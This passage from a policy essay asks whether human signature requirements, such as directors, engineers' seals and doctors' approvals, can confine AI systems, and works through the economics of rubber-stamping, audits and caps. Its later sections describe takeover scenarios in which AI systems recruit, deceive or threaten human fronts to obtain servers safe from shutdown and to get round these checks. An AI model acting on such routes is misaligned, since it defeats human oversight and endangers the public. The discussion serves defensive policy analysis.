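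| Company director | At least one human (Britain); only humans (Delaware) | Exercise independent judgement (Britain) | Britain's registry checks identity only | Often a small fine or a ban of a few years | Yes | Plentiful |
| Bank account | A human or a company | Prove identity | The bank, at opening and as money moves | A closed account; prison in serious frauds | Yes | Plentiful |
| Foreign-owned US trademark | A US-licensed lawyer | Make a reasonable inquiry | Examiners before; fraud investigators after | The right to practise, and the client's trademark | Yes, unless someone stole the name | Scarce, but one can sign thousands |
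| Foreclosure affidavit | Someone who knows the facts | Know what they swear to | A judge, seldom closely unless the homeowner objects | Lenders paid the main settlement | Only by defying an employer | Plentiful after brief training |
| Insurance refusal | A doctor, in many states | Review the claim | An outside reviewer, if the patient appeals far enough | The insurer faces the lawsuit | Only by defying an employer | Scarce, but on the payroll |
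| Company accounts | Audit partner (Britain); chief executive and finance chief (US) | Audit the accounts; certify them | Auditors check managers; regulators inspect auditors | Reputation; prison for executives who knew | Yes | Very scarce |

Drug trials have the strictest requirements of the nine, because the FDA or an ethics committee can stop a trial before the first dose and patients can leave after it starts. A new company faces no comparable check. Engineering falls in between, because a client who finds a careless engineer must still get the city's permit office to approve the plans.

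Restricting who can sign is a weaker safeguard when each person can sign without limit. Only a doctor could sign Cigna's refusals on medical grounds, yet one doctor signed 121,000 in two months. Cigna's doctors and Jeffrey Stephan, who signed affidavits for GMAC, also worked for the company that wanted the signature, so they could have lost their jobs by refusing, whereas an outside engineer would lose one client.

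### The price of a careless signature

A simple sum captures much of a front's choice. Someone willing to sign without looking will do so when

fee > effort + *p* × *L*

Effort is the value of the time that signing takes, *p* is the chance that a court or regulator holds the signer liable, and *L* is what the signer would then lose.

In an invented example, an honest review of a design costs $3,000 in an engineer's time, and rubber-stamping it costs $25. An engineer whom the board catches rubber-stamping loses $500,000 in earnings and damages. We assume that an honest review removes this risk, because the engineer finds and fixes any serious fault.

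The honest engineer then needs a fee of $3,000. The rubber-stamper needs $525 if the chance of liability is one in 1,000, and $5,025 if it is one in 100. The two fees are equal when *p* = ($3,000 − $25) / $500,000, or about 0.6%. Below that, a client who cares only about the seal can buy one from a rubber-stamper for less than an honest engineer needs to charge.

The threshold depends heavily on who signs. For somebody with only $20,000 to lose, rubber-stamping stays cheaper until the chance of liability reaches about 15%. A customer looking for a front can choose whoever will sign for the least money. Requiring a valuable licence sets a minimum on what any signer stands to lose, provided that regulators actually revoke licences. A rule that accepts any adult sets no such minimum, which helps explain why a company director is so much easier to hire than an engineer.

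AI could help by making honest review cheaper. If software let the engineer do an equally good review for $300, rubber-stamping would be worthwhile financially only when the chance of liability was below 0.055%. But AI may cut the cost of drafting much faster than the cost of reviewing. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a similar point about software in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* He estimated that coding and debugging had been only about a third of a software engineer's work. He said AI is reducing that third, but not the work of understanding code well enough to be accountable for releasing it. If the same is true of engineers and doctors, they will have many more drafts to sign without much more time to read each one.

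### What identity checks, audits and caps change

An identity check makes it easier to find the signer after someone notices a problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people notice 1% of bad signatures but can trace the signer only a fifth of the time because many names are false. The chance of liability is then 0.2%, and rubber-stamping costs $1,025. If identity checks let investigators trace every signer, the chance rises to 1% and rubber-stamping costs $5,025, which makes honest review cheaper.

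If people notice only 0.1% of bad signatures, the same check raises the cost of rubber-stamping from $125 to $525, still far below $3,000. Britain's checks on directors are probably closer to this second example, since nobody routinely asks whether a director makes any decisions.

Audits raise the chance that someone notices a rubber-stamped document. If auditors recognise such documents half the time, auditing about 1.2% of all documents is enough to bring the chance of liability to the 0.6% threshold. For the signer with $20,000 to lose, auditors would need to check about 30%. Random audits therefore work far better on licensed professionals than on people hired through a Facebook advertisement.

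A cap on the number of documents a person can sign matters because the signer can lose a career only once. Suppose each document signed without proper review has a 1% chance of exposing the signer, and the $500,000 loss comes after all the signing is done.

| Documents signed | Chance of exposure | Expected loss per document | Total cost per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $5,000 | $5,025 |
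| 100 | 63% | $3,170 | $3,195 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | $50 | $75 |

With a cap of 100 documents, honest review at $3,000 is still slightly cheaper. Without a cap, a signer could charge $100 each for 10,000 documents and collect $1 million. After $250,000 worth of time and a nearly certain $500,000 penalty, they would still be $250,000 ahead. Regulators could also make this unprofitable by catching the signer early or by charging a penalty for every document.

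A cap on signatures per person would also force an AI system that needs signatures in bulk to recruit more people, any of whom might reveal what it is doing. With a cap of 100, the system would need 100 people to get 10,000 signatures.

### Signers who cannot review

The calculations above assume that a careful review protects the signer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen when it doesn't. A human operator with little control absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to cope with unreliable speed readings.

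Suppose an engineer can't find the faults in an AI system's design, however long the review takes. An honest review then costs $3,000 and leaves *p* unchanged, so the engineer has no financial reason to do one. A heavier penalty would not make the engineer more careful. It would raise the fee and drive away people with a lot to lose, so the signing would be left to people with little to lose.

Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. A signatory requirement doesn't have to create one, because a signer can refuse in advance, unlike a pilot in a failing aircraft. Jack Gillum was not a crumple zone when Missouri took away his engineering certificate, because he had the staff and the opportunity to check the Hyatt walkways. A courier whom an AI agent hires for one innocent-looking step of a crime would be much closer to Elish's concept.

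In a 2022 article, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people were generally unable to do what the policies expected of them, and that the policies made faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works before relying on it.

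California's law on insurance refusals would have trouble meeting that standard. It lists what a doctor must consider, but it doesn't require insurers to show that their doctors have time to consider it all.

One reply to Green is that a licensed professional risks a career on a single decision, while an official using a government algorithm rarely does. The research on auditors supports this only weakly, since publishing the names of American audit partners made little measurable difference to their audits. A better reply is Judge Drozd's 2025 ruling in the Cigna case, in which he refused to accept that a doctor who merely "pushes the button" has made the decision. If other courts agree, an insurer whose doctor reviews a claim for 1.2 seconds will not have met the requirement.

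Overload also affects the people who check signatures. In *AI Won’t Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report that when American debt collectors learned to file lawsuits cheaply, the number of these suits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013. Some courts handed cases to assistants, and others relaxed their standards of evidence. More than 70% of the people sued lose because they never respond.

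Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase litigation two- to fivefold. If judges have less time for each case, anyone who signs a false statement to a court is less likely to be held liable, even if the law on signatures stays the same.

### Four premises

The argument that signatory requirements confine AI can be set out in four premises:

1. The harmful plan needs a particular act, such as forming a company or starting a drug trial.
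2. The act needs a signature.
3. Competent signatories refuse harmful acts.
4. No other route leads to the same result.

If all four premises are true, the plan fails, however capable the AI system is. The premise about refusal must hold for every signatory the system can reach, since the system needs only one willing signatory.

The signature requirement for patents doesn't confine an AI system that plans to make and sell a product, because the plan doesn't need a patent. A seller can likewise use a brand name in the United States without registering it as a trademark.

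Lawmakers or officials can waive a signature requirement. Manufacturers can design most machines without a licensed engineer, Utah is phasing out the doctor's approval of repeat prescriptions, and a draft bill in Delaware would let software manage a company. A cryptocurrency wallet has never required a named person.

But a licensing rule can bind a software company when someone enforces it. Most American states ban people without a law licence from applying legal knowledge to another person's situation. LegalZoom, a company that automates legal paperwork, faced a lawsuit under Missouri's ban in 2011. According to Curl and colleagues, it agreed to compensate customers and change its business model. It also accepted conditions in North Carolina in 2015.

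The same kind of rule threatens useful work. Upsolve, a non-profit, trained volunteers to help New Yorkers answer debt lawsuits using a form that includes obscure doctrines such as "laches". Upsolve won a court order protecting the volunteers, but an appeals court overturned the order. States have responded to such problems in opposite ways. From 2022 to 2025, the number of businesses licensed under Arizona's looser rules for legal services grew from 19 to 136, while the number in Utah's trial fell from 39 to 11 after the state's supreme court tightened the entry requirements.

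In the nine cases, signatories most often fail by not refusing to sign. Phil Crowshaw lent his name to 3,378 companies, Stephan swore to facts he hadn't checked, and Cigna's doctors signed denials without opening the files. HealthSouth published false accounts even though its executives had to certify them. In the Ketek study, the investigator who signed had invented the patients. But when federal investigators tried to fool three ethics committees with a fake surgical gel, two refused to approve it.

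There are other ways around some of the remaining requirements. Fraudsters copy engineers' seals and forge trademark lawyers' signatures. An AI agent that cannot open a bank account can use its owner's account.

All four premises are most plausible for a drug trial that tests whether a treatment works, since such a trial needs real patients and staff. A large building is another fairly good case, because a city can see the construction and stop it if there is no permit.

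### When the signer wants the result

The signatory is often the person who deployed the AI system, rather than the outsider described in the argument, whom the system must persuade. After patent offices refused to accept the AI system DABUS as an inventor, its builder, Stephen Thaler, offered his own name instead. The owner of a small company may be its only director, and a person who gives a shopping agent access to a bank account is already the bank's customer.

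Such a signer is a reasonable check on an AI system that works against the signer's own interests. A director has strong reason to reject an agent's proposal to spend the company's savings on a warehouse the company doesn't need, but much less reason to reject a plan that makes the company money by misleading its customers. Liability law can give the director a reason to refuse the second plan, but only if the director expects to get caught.

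Some harms require no legally valid act. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a phishing attack in which the attacker searches social media for employees' personal details, writes a convincing email to each, and uses the passwords they give away. None of these steps requires a signature. Their 2026 essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, points out that an attacker can also skip the slow process by which organisations adopt new technology.

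An attack with a biological weapon doesn't need a signature either, but it needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The same essay recommends screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials. A supplier who screens orders does much of what a good signatory does, because the supplier can refuse before any harm occurs and isn't working for the customer's success. Screening also works against people who don't intend to obey the law, as long as they can't get the material elsewhere.

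### The case that institutions can hold

Narayanan and Kapoor give the best case for relying on checks of this kind. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They expect capability to keep growing without limit. Loss of control would follow only if capable systems also gained enough power to cause a catastrophe, so they want society to prevent systems from gaining that much power. Financial controls and safety regulations already help prevent this, and a signatory requirement can be an additional safeguard.

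Narayanan and Kapoor predict that requiring human approval of every action would, in most settings, remove much of the benefit of automation. Either the human would become "a rubber stamp" or a less safe competitor would win the business. They prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a human when something looks wrong, and circuit breakers that stop a system automatically. They also recommend giving each system access only to what its task requires, and making its actions reversible where possible. On this view, a director's signature is of little use alone, but it could help alongside a bank that blocks odd payments and an inspector who reads the records.

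Two of their predictions are directly relevant to signatures. The first is that organisations will not let a system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. A robot that stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly would never be allowed to run a factory. Utah followed this pattern when it had physicians review its prescription chatbot's early output. RentAHuman departed from it by opening its site to strangers' AI agents.

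Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They object that existing tests involved very small sacrifices, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity. An engineer with a career to protect may be hard to talk into sealing a dangerous design. But the prediction is less reassuring about fronts. Someone who takes £500 for a directorship and faces little risk of punishment isn't obviously acting against their own interests, so the system needs only to pay them.

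Narayanan's 2026 talk adds evidence that companies still have a practical reason to keep a competent person in charge. His team tested models released over roughly the previous two years and found that accuracy had risen dramatically, but reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here includes whether an agent performs the same task consistently and whether it fails in ways that people can repair. The reason for keeping a person in charge weakens as agents become more reliable.

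He also argued that AI systems owning and running companies would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democratic government even if the systems were aligned, meaning they did what people intended. Like Hoel and Aguirre, he wants policy to prevent it. His case therefore depends on legislatures keeping humans in these roles, and Delaware is considering the opposite.

Eric Drexler (2019) offers a different reason for optimism, which depends on how developers build AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he notes that researchers usually imagine superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals, an idea based on idealised models of human decision makers. His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), is a collection of AI services. He defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

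An AI bridge design service would produce the drawings and stop. If an engineer refused to seal them, the service would not look for a more obliging engineer, because its task does not include getting the bridge built. A signature requirement would confine such a system very well, since ways around the requirement are useful only to a system that looks for them.

By late 2026 companies were selling both kinds of product. OpenAI's dots keep working between conversations, which makes them less like Drexler's services, but they ask the user to approve each purchase. *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, a later update applying Drexler's model to large language models, treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. A person or program that combines many services could supply the persistent goal that each of them lacks. Drexler's idea is therefore better as advice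 on how to build AI than as assurance that people will follow it.

### The case that AI would work through people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who later joined Anthropic, doubts that needing human help would hold AI back. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagines AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinating to overthrow humanity, leaving their motives for later essays. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each.

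Humans could switch off the servers, so AI systems would need servers that were safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggests that the systems could recruit human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. The systems might use deception, threats, or a promise to treat their helpers well once AI was in charge. Because the property would officially belong to humans, the authorities could find it very hard to recognise the danger.

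Every signature in this plan could be genuine. The lease would have a real tenant and the bank would know its customer. Karnofsky's methods also change a signer's incentives. A promise of future favour adds a reason to sign beyond the fee, and a threat adds a reason not to refuse. The risk of losing a licence worth $500,000 may not deter someone who believes that refusing would be worse.

Recruiting people carries risks for the AI systems. If one person in 1,000 agreed to help and one in 100 reported the approach to the police (both figures are invented), the systems would generate about ten reports for every ally they gained. Choosing carefully whom to approach would lower that ratio, and police in different places might not connect the reports. A duty on banks, registries and licensing boards to share the requests they refuse would help police make those connections.

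Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts they would be enough, because revolts can spread quickly once people see a chance of winning. His scenario also needs only a modest amount of property to get started, so a few allies might suffice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic still. The chapter "We'd Lose" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* addresses how an AI system stuck inside a computer could threaten anyone. *Resources for Chapter 6*, on the book's website, calls trying to counter or contain a superintelligent system "a dicey affair". *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the same site, gives their view that if we rush to build such a system, the most likely outcome is that it consumes the Earth's resources for some purpose of its own and wipes out humanity, though they don't claim complete certainty.

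If they are right, signatures could fail even when everyone is honest. An engineer might review a design carefully and still approve it because no human could detect the harm. Once the AI system had its own factories and technology, it would no longer need anyone's approval. Signatory requirements could therefore matter only early on, while the system still depended on ordinary companies for money, land and equipment.

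Narayanan and Kapoor reject the assumption that AI would outclass its human reviewers so completely, because the reviewers would have AI too. They note that the advances that help a system deceive people also help people detect deception, and that defenders can examine the system's internals. Regulators could measure how much AI helps signatories detect deception. They could give practising engineers and ethics committees a mix of sound plans and plans in which an AI system had hidden a serious fault, let half of the reviewers use AI, and count how many of the faulty plans each group refused to sign.
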